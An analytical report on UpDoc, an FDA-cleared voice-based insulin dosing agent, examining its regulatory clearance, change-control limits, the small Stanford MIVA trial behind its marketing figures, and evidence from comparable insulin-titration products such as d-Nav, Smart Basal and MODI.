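A 100% pass rate means the software passed every test UpDoc ran, so how much the rate tells us depends on those tests. A good set of tests can cover every fixed dosing rule and limit, but no set can cover everything a patient might say. Suppose UpDoc tried 300 typical spoken reports and the agent recorded all of them correctly. The true error rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, the agent would record three or four reports a year incorrectly for a patient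 who reports once a day. The public documents do not show whether UpDoc runs such tests on the agent.

Every change must also keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave "core clinical decision-making" unaltered. This still allows changes that affect doses. For example, a patient's last five fasting readings might be 118, 122, 120, 125 and 150 mg/dL, and the top of the target range 130. The average of the last three is 132, which would lead to a dose increase, but the average of all five is 127, which would not. If UpDoc changed the number of readings it averages from three to five, this patient's instruction would change, and the software would still be deterministic.

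The permission to add dosing features seems broader. UpDoc told the FDA that it would only expand "existing dosing workflow options within the cleared dosing logic". But carbohydrate counting requires a calculation that the cleared version appears to lack. The FDA may have accepted this because d-Nav already counts carbohydrates, or because the full plan sets narrower limits.

UpDoc must tell users about changes in the app, the clinician portal and the instructions for use. It must also keep records that link each change to its reasons and tests.

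#### Replacing the language model

The list does not include replacing the language model or changing its prompts. The permission to add languages covers "patient instructions and app UI", meaning the app's text and screens. It does not clearly allow the agent to hold insulin conversations in Spanish, where its error rate could differ.

Under the FDA's letter, a change outside the plan requires a new submission if it alters the intended use in a major way or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. UpDoc makes the first assessment, and FDA rules require it to review, approve and document the change. UpDoc would be breaking the law if it wrongly decided against a new submission.

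A new model could extract readings or symptoms differently, so replacing the current one could well require a new 510(k). UpDoc might conclude otherwise if the old and new models gave the same results in thorough tests. It would normally keep that assessment in its own files.

The issue is likely to come up, because companies that supply language models regularly retire old versions. In August 2026, Vakili said that improving models make conversations more seamless. This suggests that UpDoc updates its models, but he did not say it about the cleared insulin product. It is not publicly known whether the model has changed since December 2025, or whether the full plan has rules for such a change.

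### How UpDoc's evidence compares with that of other AI devices

Many AI devices reach the US market without a clinical trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted trial results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had been assessed on patient-centered outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

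UpDoc is not in the survey because the FDA cleared it 18 days after the cutoff. It would probably have counted as a device without a trial. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, and UpDoc's summary contains none, even though the founders had registered their Stanford trial. The survey may have missed trials of other devices for the same reason, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted. They also acknowledge that without a comparison group they cannot tell whether AI devices have less evidence than devices without AI.

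The survey also uses a strict definition of a patient-centered outcome, which excludes bodily measurements that a study does not link to clinical events. A trial that showed only better glucose control would not qualify, although doctors routinely use glucose and HbA1c to judge diabetes treatment.

Radiology products make up 78% of the devices, and only three of those 1,059 had a registered trial. Of the other 298 devices, 31 had one, or about 10%. UpDoc is closer to this second group because it changes a patient's treatment and does not analyze images. Most devices in that group also had no registered trial, but the share without one was smaller than in the full set.

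UpDoc looks more unusual by another count. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, of which only 24% had no clinical performance study of any kind. Such studies are often much simpler than trials. For example, a company might run its software on stored scans and compare the results with doctors' diagnoses. UpDoc's submission had no clinical testing, which would put it in that 24%.

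According to the same article, devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This does not show that a study would have prevented the recalls, because the devices with and without studies may differ in other ways.

### Whether the FDA should have required clinical data

The strongest reason not to require a trial is that UpDoc's dosing rules are fixed. Engineers can check them against thousands of combinations of readings, doses and limits, including rare ones that a trial of a few hundred patients might never produce. The clinician also sets the plan and the maximum dose. A trial would take time, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that software can change so quickly that the tested version is obsolete by the time the trial ends.

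Drug dose calculators are also a familiar product. Innolitics counts 55 clearances under UpDoc's product code. FDA's *TPLC* page, which combines safety data on all these products, shows about 1,400 problem reports from 2021 to early 2026. Most concerned wireless connections or other software problems. Four described a dose calculation error, and seven involved hypoglycemia. These numbers are mildly reassuring, but users do not report every problem, and the page does not show how many patients used the products.

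The main argument against relying on equivalence is that a predicate may have little evidence behind it. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. This concern partly applies to UpDoc's chain of predicates. Neither UpDoc's summary nor d-Nav's included clinical data, and the nursing home study of My Insulin Doser tested a different algorithm. The separate trial of d-Nav supports frequent insulin adjustment by software, but its patients entered their data on a keypad.

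The case for clearance without a trial is therefore much stronger for the dose calculation than for the conversation, where a misheard reading or a missed symptom could still lead to a wrong dose. UpDoc could measure these errors without a long trial. It could record conversations with a varied group of patients, have people note each reading, dose and symptom, and publish how often the agent's record differed from theirs. UpDoc may already have done such a study for the FDA, but neither public document reports one.

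## The Stanford randomized trial

UpDoc's efficacy figures come from its founders' Stanford trial, Managing Insulin with Voice AI (MIVA), which ran at four of the university's primary care clinics.

### How the trial worked

Nayak and colleagues looked for English-speaking adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start once-daily basal insulin or adjust their dose. They screened 330 people and randomly assigned 39 to a voice assistant or to usual care. Seven of the 39 never completed enrollment, which left 16 patients in each group. The patients' average age was 55, and their average HbA1c was 9.6%, well above the 7% that doctors commonly aim for.

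Patients in the voice group checked in once a day with the Alexa smart speaker, which told them to keep their dose or change it by a specific amount.

In the control group, clinicians adjusted the insulin as they normally would. These patients had an online log to fill in every day and a smart speaker that reminded them to do so. Both groups had a device that prompted them daily, but only the voice group's device gave dosing instructions. The trial followed each patient for eight weeks and was open label, meaning everyone knew who was in which group.

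The main outcome, time to "optimal insulin dose", was the number of days until a patient's fasting glucose, averaged over three days, reached the goal. The researchers also counted how many patients had their glucose under control at eight weeks, defined as an average fasting level below 130 mg/dL.

The team based its sample size on an earlier trial of d-Nav. With 32 patients, the Stanford trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 84% of the voice group and 40% of the control group reached glycemic control, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect.

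### What the researchers found

The voice group did much better on most measures. The table's last column gives the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well.

| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to glucose goal | 15 days | More than 56 days | Not calculated (P = .006) |
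| Patients with glucose under control | 81.3% | 25.0% | 56.3 points (21.4 to 91.1) |
| Change in fasting glucose, mg/dL | −45.9 | +23.0 | −68.9 (−107.1 to −30.7) |
| Insulin doses taken, according to logs | 82.9% | 50.2% | 32.7 points (8.0 to 57.4) |
| Change in diabetes distress, 0–20 scale | −1.9 | +1.7 | −3.6 (−6.8 to −0.4) |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| Diabetes visits per patient | 1.3 | 1.3 | Not reported |
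| Episodes of nonsevere hypoglycemia | 11 | 10 | Not reported |

The P value of .006 means that, if the two kinds of care worked equally well, chance would produce a difference this large about six times in 1,000. The control group's median is "more than 56 days" because fewer than half of those patients reached their goal before the trial ended. Healio's *Voice-based AI app reduces time to optimal basal insulin dose* (2023) gave the median as 56 days, but that is only the length of the trial.

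Surveys showed no significant difference in patients' attitudes toward health technology or taking medication. Diabetes distress improved in the voice group, which Dr. Sue, a physician who discussed the trial on her blog, attributed to the reassurance of the AI's guidance. Chance may also have contributed, because unusually high and low scores tend to move back toward the average when people repeat a survey. The voice group started with a higher distress score than the other group, 8.4 against 6.5, and the average changes would put them at about 6.5 and 8.2 respectively.

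#### Safety

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycemia. The voice group had 11 milder episodes, and the software responded to each by reducing the insulin dose, without a clinician stepping in. The control group recorded a similar number, 10, which is somewhat reassuring, and it may have had more because some of its patients kept incomplete logs.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out serious harm. If the risk of severe hypoglycemia over eight weeks were one in six, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 patients had it ((5/6)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). diaTribe's *Can an AI Chatbot Revolutionize Insulin Dosing?*, an article for people with diabetes, noted the trial's small size and advised against using Alexa or any other AI tool for insulin dosing.

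Clinicians also changed the plans of four of the 16 patients in the voice group, once each. One change was a dose increase, and the other three were to settings such as the glucose target and the maximum dose. Dr. Sue took these changes as a sign that the algorithms still need work. The changes could equally show that supervision worked as intended, because clinicians had chosen the original settings.

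### Why more frequent dose changes could explain the result

Patients in the voice group had a dose change about every eight days, compared with every five weeks in the control group. Since titration takes several steps, more frequent changes should bring patients to their target sooner. The two groups had the same number of clinic visits, so extra appointments don't explain the difference.

The results within the voice group fit this explanation. The 13 patients who achieved control checked in on 54 of the 56 days and had 8.2 dose changes on average. The group averages imply that the other three checked in on only about 33 days and had three or four changes. This is weak evidence, because patients who skip check-ins may also skip injections.

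The daily conversation may also have helped because a patient who expects a question about last night's insulin has a reason to remember it. Another smart speaker trial suggests that such contact can improve glucose even when the software doesn't adjust the insulin dose. It tested a 12-week behavioral program on 112 adults aged 65 or older with type 2 diabetes, according to epocrates' *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (2026). The trial's paper, *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*, reports that HbA1c was 0.48 percentage points lower with the speaker than with usual care (95% interval 0.11 to 0.85).

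The Stanford trial compared usual care with a package of daily contact, automatic dose changes and a voice interface, so it can't separate their effects. To test whether voice matters, the researchers would have needed a third group that typed its readings into an ordinary app with the same dosing rules. The results support the package as a whole, and frequent dose changes are the most likely reason it worked.

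### Why the effect may be smaller than it looks

The small sample leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. The interval for glucose control runs from 21 to 91 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true advantage of less than half the reported 56 points.

The seven patients who dropped out before the analysis add to the uncertainty. Nayak and colleagues called their analysis intention-to-treat, which normally means counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Suppose four of the seven had been in the voice group and three in the control group. If none of them had achieved glycemic control, the rates would be 65% (13 of 20) and 21% (4 of 19), which is still a large gap. In the unlikely worst case, where the four had failed and the three had succeeded, the rates would be 65% and 37%, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

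#### Missing readings in the control group

A more serious problem is that the results depended on what patients logged. Voice patients had a strong reason to report their readings, because they received a dosing instruction in return, and they did so on 89% of days. Control patients filled in a form that gave them no immediate benefit.

The trial could miss a control patient who reached the glucose goal but didn't log it. The researchers searched medical records for missing values, but patients averaged 1.3 visits, so those records probably contained few fasting readings. When readings from the last three days were missing, the researchers used the last three available readings. If a patient had stopped logging, these could be weeks old and wouldn't show a later improvement.

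The adherence result has the same weakness. Adherence in the control group averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. This is close to the largest spread possible for a percentage, so some patients probably logged almost every dose and others almost none. Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether a patient with an incomplete log had skipped insulin or taken it without logging it, so the true difference in adherence could be much smaller than 33 points.

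#### A control group that got worse

Fasting glucose rose by 23 mg/dL in the control group, which accounts for a third of the 69 mg/dL difference between the groups. The rise might be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 to a rise of 55, and only 14 control patients had enough readings for this comparison. If the control group had stayed level, the voice group's advantage would still have been substantial, at about 46 mg/dL.

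Usual care was also not very intensive. In some health systems, nurses or pharmacists adjust insulin between visits under a fixed protocol. The voice assistant might have had a much smaller advantage over such a program, or none.

#### No HbA1c result

The researchers measured HbA1c at the start but used fasting glucose to judge the treatment, because eight weeks is too short for HbA1c to show the full effect. Fasting glucose doesn't show how high glucose rises after meals. The trial also didn't show whether patients would keep checking in for a year. Nayak and colleagues noted that people often use digital health tools less over time.

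A later review, *A Scoping Review of Digital Behavioral Approaches to Improve Medication Adherence*, seems to have confused HbA1c with fasting glucose control. It lists a significant HbA1c result for the trial, with a P value of .005, but that is the trial's P value for the share of patients whose fasting glucose was under control.

#### Who took part

The researchers chose a voice interface partly to help older patients and people who struggle with technology. But the trial excluded anyone without a smartphone or a stable internet connection at home, according to Stanford Health Care's listing, *Managing Insulin With a Voice AI*. The oldest participant was 74. The trial may therefore have missed the patients who might gain most from a voice interface. It also included no patients who don't speak English.

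These problems probably don't explain the whole benefit. The difference was large, random assignment makes the groups reasonably comparable, and more frequent adjustment should help for a simple medical reason. But the trial is much better evidence that the approach can work than that it triples the number of patients whose diabetes is under control. Nayak told Healio that the trial was a "proof of concept" and that larger studies with more diverse patients were needed.

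### The registry entry and the founders' interests

Researchers register trials in public databases so that others can check whether they changed their outcomes after seeing the data. Syfrah (2021) reproduces this trial's entry in the US register, NCT05081011, which lists the same outcomes as the paper. However, the team submitted the entry on 5 October 2021, more than six months after the first patient enrolled. Because the trial was open-label, the researchers could have seen some early results by then. There is no sign that they changed the outcomes, but the entry can't rule it out.

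The entry lists five primary outcomes: time to the glucose goal, adherence and three survey scores. Testing several outcomes makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. A simple correction for five tests would require a P value of .01 or less instead of the usual .05. Time to the goal (.006) would pass, adherence (.01) would be borderline and distress (.03) would fail. The best-known result, 81% versus 25%, was a secondary outcome, although the researchers had used it to calculate the sample size.

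In the Stanford article *'Smart speaker' shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes*, Flynn (2024) reported that the university's Clinical Excellence Research Center funded the trial. Nayak and colleagues wrote the software without funding, and Amazon was not involved in the study. Flynn also disclosed that Nayak and Vakili had founded UpDoc to sell a platform based on the same model of care.

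The two founders were the paper's first authors, and they and Stanford professor Kevin Schulman were the trial's principal investigators. The team analyzed the data in January and February 2023, around the time the founders started the company. By the time the paper came out that December, the founders stood to gain from a good result. This is common when researchers develop a medical product and doesn't make the data wrong, but it makes an independent trial more valuable.

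### What the trial shows about the cleared product

The software in the trial used no large language model, even for the conversation. The team finished developing and testing it in February 2021, 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In their paper, Nayak and colleagues mentioned large language models only as a recent advance that could make future systems more engaging.

The "AI" in the trial's name refers to the conversation through Alexa, not the rule-based dosing. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomized trials. One tested insulin adjustment by conversation and is almost certainly the Stanford trial. The review's definition excluded systems that consist only of fixed rules, so the trial presumably qualified because of its voice interface.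 The review concluded that small samples and short follow-up limit the evidence from all seven trials.

The trial supports one important part of UpDoc's cleared product, the rule-based dose changes between appointments. If frequent adjustment caused most of the benefit, patients who use UpDoc for basal insulin should benefit similarly, provided the software records their readings correctly.

The trial tested Alexa, so it can't show how well a language model would do the same job. A language model can probably handle casual speech better than Alexa could in 2021, but it can also make different mistakes. The trial's published outcomes don't include how often Alexa misheard a glucose reading or a dose.

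The cleared product can also require patients to report much more. Trial patients needed to report little more than one fasting reading and one injection a day. An UpDoc patient who takes basal insulin once a day and mealtime insulin three times might report four injections and several glucose readings each day, which takes more effort and gives the software more chances to record something incorrectly. UpDoc also acts on a wider range of symptoms than the trial's software, which had emergency protocols for low and high glucose.

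Some coverage of the clearance does not clearly distinguish UpDoc's system from the one tested in the trial. In July 2026, Digital Health Insights described the clearance and then said the 2023 paper had found that "the technology" improved glucose control. The publication did add that UpDoc was founded after the trial. Vakili was more exact when he told Healthcare Innovation that the trial used a different system but the same "care delivery model".

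### What "remote patient intervention" means

In the 2023 paper, Nayak and colleagues defined remote patient intervention as using data from remote monitoring to manage a disease and its medications in real time under physician-approved protocols. They gave insulin dosing as one example and suggested high blood pressure and heart failure as others.

In 2026, Vakili defined remote patient intervention slightly differently, telling Healthcare Innovation that it is when "clinical AI" acts on monitoring data to deliver care under a physician's direction. The earlier definition described what the system does and could cover a simple dosing calculator, but the newer one requires AI that takes over work from a licensed clinician.

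UpDoc's *Augmenting clinical care with AI*, hosted by its investor Pear VC, credits the founders with inventing both the model and the term. They may well have coined the term, but the practice is older. Their own paper cites earlier apps and devices that helped patients adjust insulin at home. Nayak and colleagues believed their use of conversational voice AI to do this was new.

### Where UpDoc's efficacy figures come from

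UpDoc advertises a threefold improvement in chronic disease measures, a 65% increase in medication adherence and five times the clinical capacity with the same labor. These figures appear on Pear VC's site and in UpDoc's *A new era of AI-powered care*, a copy of the company's homepage on another site. The homepage copy attributes them to the first clinical study of a remote patient intervention system. It doesn't show how UpDoc calculated them, but they closely match the Stanford results.

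UpDoc's claim of a threefold improvement in "chronic disease metrics" most likely refers to the share of patients whose glucose was under control, which was 81.3% versus 25.0%, a ratio of 3.25. If so, the claim is based on a single measure in one disease, although the wording suggests an average over several measures or diseases. Because the trial had so few patients, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8.

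The 65% adherence figure is the relative difference between the two groups (82.9% ÷ 50.2% = 1.65). The absolute difference is 33 percentage points. "Increase" may also suggest that patients became more adherent over time, but the trial compared two groups. At the company's launch in January 2024, Fox reported UpDoc's figure as 60%. Both the 60% and 65% figures depend on the incomplete control logs.

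The fivefold figure is the most misleading. The voice group had 7.3 dose changes per patient and the control group 1.6, a ratio of 4.6. Vakili described this to Healthcare Innovation as "five times more care delivered" with the same labor. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the plausible range for the ratio at about 1.6 to 13.

The trial suggests that software can make many more dose changes without extra visits, but it also doesn't show that a clinician can take on more patients. For a clinic to have five times the capacity, each patient would have to need only a fifth of the staff time. Patients in the two groups had the same number of visits, and the researchers did not report how long clinicians spent setting up plans or checking data in the portal.

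UpDoc also said at its launch that patients managed by the AI needed fewer doctor's visits to get their diabetes under control, and Flynn wrote "far fewer" in an article for Stanford. The trial supports this only indirectly. Patients with the voice assistant went to the clinic about as often as those without it, and each group had about 21 visits in total. Because more patients in the voice group achieved control, that group had 1.6 visits for each patient who did, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

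## Trials of other software that adjusts insulin

Researchers have run larger trials than the Stanford one on software that frequently adjusts insulin doses. Most of these products do not converse with patients, so the results help in judging the part of UpDoc that sets the dose, but not its language model.

### The d-Nav trial

The most informative trial tested d-Nav, UpDoc's predicate. It recruited 181 adults with type 2 diabetes at centers in Detroit, Minneapolis and Des Moines (Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues, *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients*, 2019). The patients were aged 21 to 70, had an HbA1c between 7.5% and 11%, and had been on the same insulin regimen for at least three months.

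The researchers randomly assigned 93 patients to use a handheld d-Nav device and 88 to rely on clinicians for dose changes. The device had a built-in glucose meter, so nobody had to type in or speak a reading. Patients using it tested their glucose before each injection, and it displayed the dose to take. Over six months, both groups were scheduled for three visits and four phone calls with health professionals.

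The table combines results from the paper with details from Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) and medwireNews' *d-Nav system helps people with type 2 diabetes optimize insulin doses* (2019).

| Result over six months | d-Nav and support | Support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in HbA1c | −1.0 point, from 8.7% | −0.3 points, from 8.5% |
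| Patients with HbA1c below 8% | From 23% to 62% | From 32% to 33% |
| Patients whose HbA1c got worse | 15% | 43% |
| Daily insulin per kg of body weight | From 0.77 to 1.24 units | From 0.71 to 0.76 units |
| Average weight gain | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Hypoglycemia per patient per month | 0.29 events | 0.29 events |
| Patients with severe hypoglycemia | 3 | 2 |

HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points more with d-Nav. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a fairly precise 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.0 points. Because HbA1c is measured with a blood test, the result also avoids a serious weakness of the Stanford trial, which depended on patients' logs.

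The d-Nav patients improved because they took much more insulin. The average increase would take a 90 kg person from 69 to 112 units a day. The software changed each patient's dose an average of 1.1 times a week, and about 15% of the changes were decreases. Richard Bergenstal told Healio that clinicians changed doses in the control group about a tenth as often, "because you just don't have the data".

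The trial can't show whether d-Nav chose better doses than a clinician would have or just changed them more often. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group whose clinicians adjusted insulin weekly using the same readings.

The similar rates of hypoglycemia are reassuring because the d-Nav group took much more insulin. But the rates varied widely between patients, and the data are roughly compatible with a true difference of a quarter of an event per month in either direction. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two severe episodes in the past year. In a commentary that medwireNews quotes, Mark Evans and Rajna Golubic of the University of Cambridge asked whether automatic titration would cause more hypoglycemia in high-risk patients.

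#### Human support and the British studies

Bergenstal described the visits and calls as a "confidence builder". Staff checked that everything was working and reassured patients who feared that needing more insulin meant they were getting worse. Evans and Golubic warned that if d-Nav depended on this much contact, many health services would struggle to provide it. Both groups received the contact, so the trial doesn't show how well the device works alone. Hygieia's regular service also includes care specialists who phone and meet patients, correct mistakes and look for unusual cases.

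Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviewed the evidence on d-Nav for the country's health service. Hygieia claimed that the product would let clinics support more patients without extra appointments, but NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* found no published evidence for this.

The review also covers three British studies, all funded by Hygieia and without control groups. In one, 94 patients lowered their average HbA1c from 9.2% to 7.5% within a year. Another 28 withdrew, 19 of them (about one in six of all participants) because of problems using the device correctly. Some of those 19 might have managed better with a spoken conversation.

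A second British study followed patients for an average of 2.8 years, during which HbA1c fell from 9.4% to 7.1%. It included only people who had used the service for more than 19.5 months, so it suggests that the benefit can last in patients who stay with the service but does not show how many do.

### Patients who adjust their own insulin

Patients can also adjust basal insulin themselves if a clinician gives them a simple rule. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* describes one that a hospital in Singapore used with 33 people new to insulin. They started with 10 units at bedtime and reviewed the dose every three days:

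- If their average fasting glucose was above 180 mg/dL, they added 4 units.
- If it was between 126 and 180 mg/dL, they added 2 units.
- If fasting glucose was below 72 mg/dL, they took 4 units fewer.

Dose increases stopped when readings reached the target range or the dose reached 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight. Patients entered their readings into an app that did the arithmetic, though they could have done it on paper. The review calls the study randomized but also says it had no control group, so the study is more useful as an example of a dosing rule than as evidence of an effect.

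Better evidence comes from AT.LANTUS, a trial of almost 5,000 patients published in 2005. HbA1c fell by about 1.2 points in patients who used a simple rule, without software, to adjust their own basal insulin every three days, and by about 1.1 points in patients whose clinicians adjusted it at visits.

*Insights into the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mobile Insulin Titration Application* describes a typical paper worksheet for adjusting insulin. Patients do most of the work themselves, with some teaching and unpredictable follow-up, and the paper reports that dose changes can be delayed by three to six months. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a review of connected insulin pens, says that rules for adjusting doses remain underused because the versions tested in trials are hard to apply in everyday care.

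UpDoc may therefore help mainly by getting patients to follow a rule that doctors already know works. It would probably show a smaller advantage in a trial against a well-taught paper rule than in one against quarterly visits.

### Insulia and My Dose Coach

Two earlier apps, Insulia and My Dose Coach, put such rules on a phone. Insulia suggests a basal dose when the patient asks, using goals the patient's doctor has set. Its main trial, TeleDiab-2, tested a predecessor called Diabeo-Basal in 191 people with an average HbA1c of 8.9%, according to *The Effectiveness of an App (Insulia) in Recommending Basal Insulin Doses*.

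In the three-group trial, HbA1c fell over four months by 1.48 points with the app, 1.44 points with an automated voice-response system and 0.92 points with standard care. The two systems added about half a point to the substantial improvement under standard care. In the Stanford trial, by contrast, the control group's glucose rose, which made the voice assistant's advantage look larger.

TeleDiab-2 also comes close to comparing a voice system with an ordinary app, which the Stanford trial did not do. The two produced almost the same result. If their dosing rules were similar, using voice instead of a screen made little difference to HbA1c. But voice-response systems of that period were far less flexible than a language model, so better conversation could still help some people start or keep using the software.

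With My Dose Coach, the clinician enters a dosing plan, and the app calculates the patient's median fasting glucose and recommends a basal insulin dose. *Digital Health Interventions for Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, found three studies of the app, which followed patients for 12 weeks to six months. All three reported that app users did significantly better than a control group at reaching fasting glucose targets, and two reported a significant fall in HbA1c. In one study, 58.9% of patients reached a glucose target of 90 to 130 mg/dL.

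### Trials that found no advantage

Results are more mixed for software that uses AI to choose or adapt the dose. Five of the seven trials in the systematic review by Rodrigues and colleagues were in people with type 1 diabetes, which UpDoc does not treat. The review excluded systems that use only fixed rules, so it does not include the d-Nav trial.

Several of the trials measured time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. These four found no clear advantage for the AI system:

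| AI system | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS, which recommends doses to hospital doctors | 149 inpatients with type 2 | Senior endocrinologists | Time in range 76.4% v 73.6%; not inferior |
| ABC4D, which adapts mealtime doses | 37 adults with type 1 | A calculator that doesn't adapt | No significant difference in time in range |
| PEPPER, which also adapts mealtime doses | Adults with type 1 | A standard calculator | Time in range 62.5% v 58.4%; not significant |
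| NAP, a neural network that controls an insulin pump | 15 adults with type 1 | The algorithm it imitates | Time in range 86.1% v 87.3% |

Outperforming the comparison group was harder in these trials than in the d-Nav trial. They compared the hospital system with specialists who had more than ten years' experience, and ABC4D and PEPPER with other calculators. NAP's designers only wanted to match an existing algorithm while using less computing power.

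Patients' trust may also have affected the results. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, which could have limited any benefit from better doses. PEPPER's patients accepted 87% of its doses, but that trial ended early because a device it used was discontinued, which made any benefit harder to detect.

*Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* summarizes two further trials in type 1 diabetes that also found no superiority. In one, with 80 participants, a system that gave dosing advice did not significantly improve time in range or HbA1c. In the other, with 122 participants who used insulin pumps, an automated system was not inferior to physicians who adjusted insulin intensively.

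Together, the trials suggest that software helps most when doses would otherwise rarely change. When experts already adjust insulin frequently, a good system can match their results but has little room to improve on them.

Rodrigues and colleagues similarly conclude that results depended less on whether AI was used than on factors such as the level of automation and the quality of the data. They also credit fully automated insulin pumps with better glucose control, but much of that claim rests on a trial with only six participants and no statistical tests.

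The results of the seven trials were most consistent on safety, as none found an increase in severe hypoglycemia. However, the reviewers judged only one trial to have a low risk of bias. The hospital trial lasted five days, and the NAP trial consisted of two 20-hour hotel stays, so neither could reveal much about rare harms.

### Smart Basal and MODI

Two recently cleared products do much the same job as UpDoc but don't use a language model. The FDA cleared Smart Basal, from the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, on 18 November 2025, five weeks before UpDoc. A clinician enters a starting dose and a maximum, and the software recommends a basal dose every day, using data from a continuous glucose monitor and the doses the patient logs.

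Unlike UpDoc, Dexcom submitted a clinical study. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* (2025), 14 adults took part at two US sites. Their average time in range rose from 30.8% to 51.5%, and none had severe hypoglycemia. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from wearing a sensor or from the study staff's attention.

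The study also tested an early version that had no screen for patients. Each day, clinicians reviewed the recommended dose and passed it on. They accepted 387 of 401 recommendations unchanged and corrected the other 14. Thirteen of the corrections were due to an outage that cut off the software's data. In the last case, a patient had logged the same dose twice, the software recommended zero units, and a clinician overrode it.

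That single error is relevant to UpDoc, which also depends on what patients report. A fixed rule turned a wrong entry into a wrong dose, and a person caught it. The FDA's documents on UpDoc don't describe a daily check by a person, although the limit on each dose change should normally prevent a drop to zero.

Dexcom changed the algorithm after the study and used computer simulations to check that the new version's doses were still suitable. The product patients receive therefore differs from the tested one in both interface and dosing rules. The study is modest evidence, but it is more than UpDoc's submission contained.

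The difference in evidence is probably due to the choice of predicate. Smart Basal is in the class of insulin therapy adjustment devices, whose special controls require "Robust data demonstrating the clinical validity" of the recommendations. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, so it falls under the lung-calculator regulation, which has no such requirement. UpDoc can also take readings from a continuous glucose monitor, so the two products overlap.

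Dexcom's label is also narrower. UpDoc supports 14 insulins, but Dexcom's system is labeled only for glargine U-100, because no other insulin was tested with it.

MODI, from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, received FDA clearance in September 2026. Pennic (2026) reported in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* that it is for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject basal insulin, with or without mealtime insulin. It uses glucose monitor data and logged injections to send patients new doses. Smart Basal already used continuous glucose monitor data to calculate basal doses, although Pennic calls MODI the first app of its kind driven by such a monitor in the headline.

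MODI cannot hold a conversation, but it seems to have more freedom over the dose than UpDoc. Pennic wrote that clinicians do not have to set rigid dosing parameters for MODI in advance or approve each change, whereas UpDoc computes every dose from a plan that a clinician has entered.

In March 2026, while MODI was still an investigational device, DreaMed Diabetes (2026) announced a study in Slovenia that it said showed safe use and improved glucose control. It is unclear what clinical data supported MODI's clearance and whether they included this study.

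If MODI is in the same class as Smart Basal, DreaMed had to show that MODI's recommendations were clinically valid, but it may not have needed a new trial to do so. The FDA cleared the company's earlier product for clinicians, also described as an insulin therapy adjustment device, based on software testing with no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *endo.digital Platform*.

### How far these results apply to UpDoc

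Several products that adjust insulin every few days, using different rules, have improved glucose control compared with infrequent adjustment when patients followed their instructions. UpDoc's fixed rules work on the same principle, so they will probably have a similar effect.

The size of the benefit and the risk of hypoglycemia are harder to transfer from one program to another, because two reasonable rules can give different doses. For a patient who takes 10 units of basal insulin and has an average fasting glucose of 128 mg/dL, the Singapore rule would add 2 units, while UpDoc, with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, would not change the dose. If the patient's glucose then fell to 65 mg/dL, the Singapore rule would cut the dose by 4 units at once. UpDoc's default limit of 20% would allow a cut of only 2 units that day, though the software could lower the dose again the next day.

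Mealtime insulin makes the problem harder. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* points out that fasting glucose can be a poor guide to the basal dose if the patient ate late or took fast-acting insulin at bedtime. Such a patient may wake with a good reading even though the basal dose is wrong. Trials of basal insulin alone, such as TeleDiab-2, therefore provide little evidence about UpDoc's basal-bolus plans. The d-Nav trial is more relevant because it included patients on several regimens.

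Every d-Nav study that NICE reviewed used the handheld device, but Hygieia now also offers a phone app. Hygieia said the software was the same, but NICE found no evidence on whether switching to the app affected the results. UpDoc differs from the handheld device in more ways than the app does, because it has its own dosing rules, acts on symptoms and can take readings from a conversation.

The FDA based its finding of substantial equivalence on software, cybersecurity and usability tests, so the finding doesn't close this gap. No public study has compared the two products in patients.

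Dexcom's Smart Basal and its predicate, Welldoc's BlueStar, are legally equivalent but calculate different kinds of insulin doses. BlueStar calculates fast-acting insulin for meals, partly from the carbohydrates in the food. Smart Basal calculates one long-acting dose a day and is not for patients who take fast-acting insulin. Dexcom said in its summary for the FDA that the two had the same intended use, and the agency agreed. They are equivalent as insulin calculators, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on a patient.

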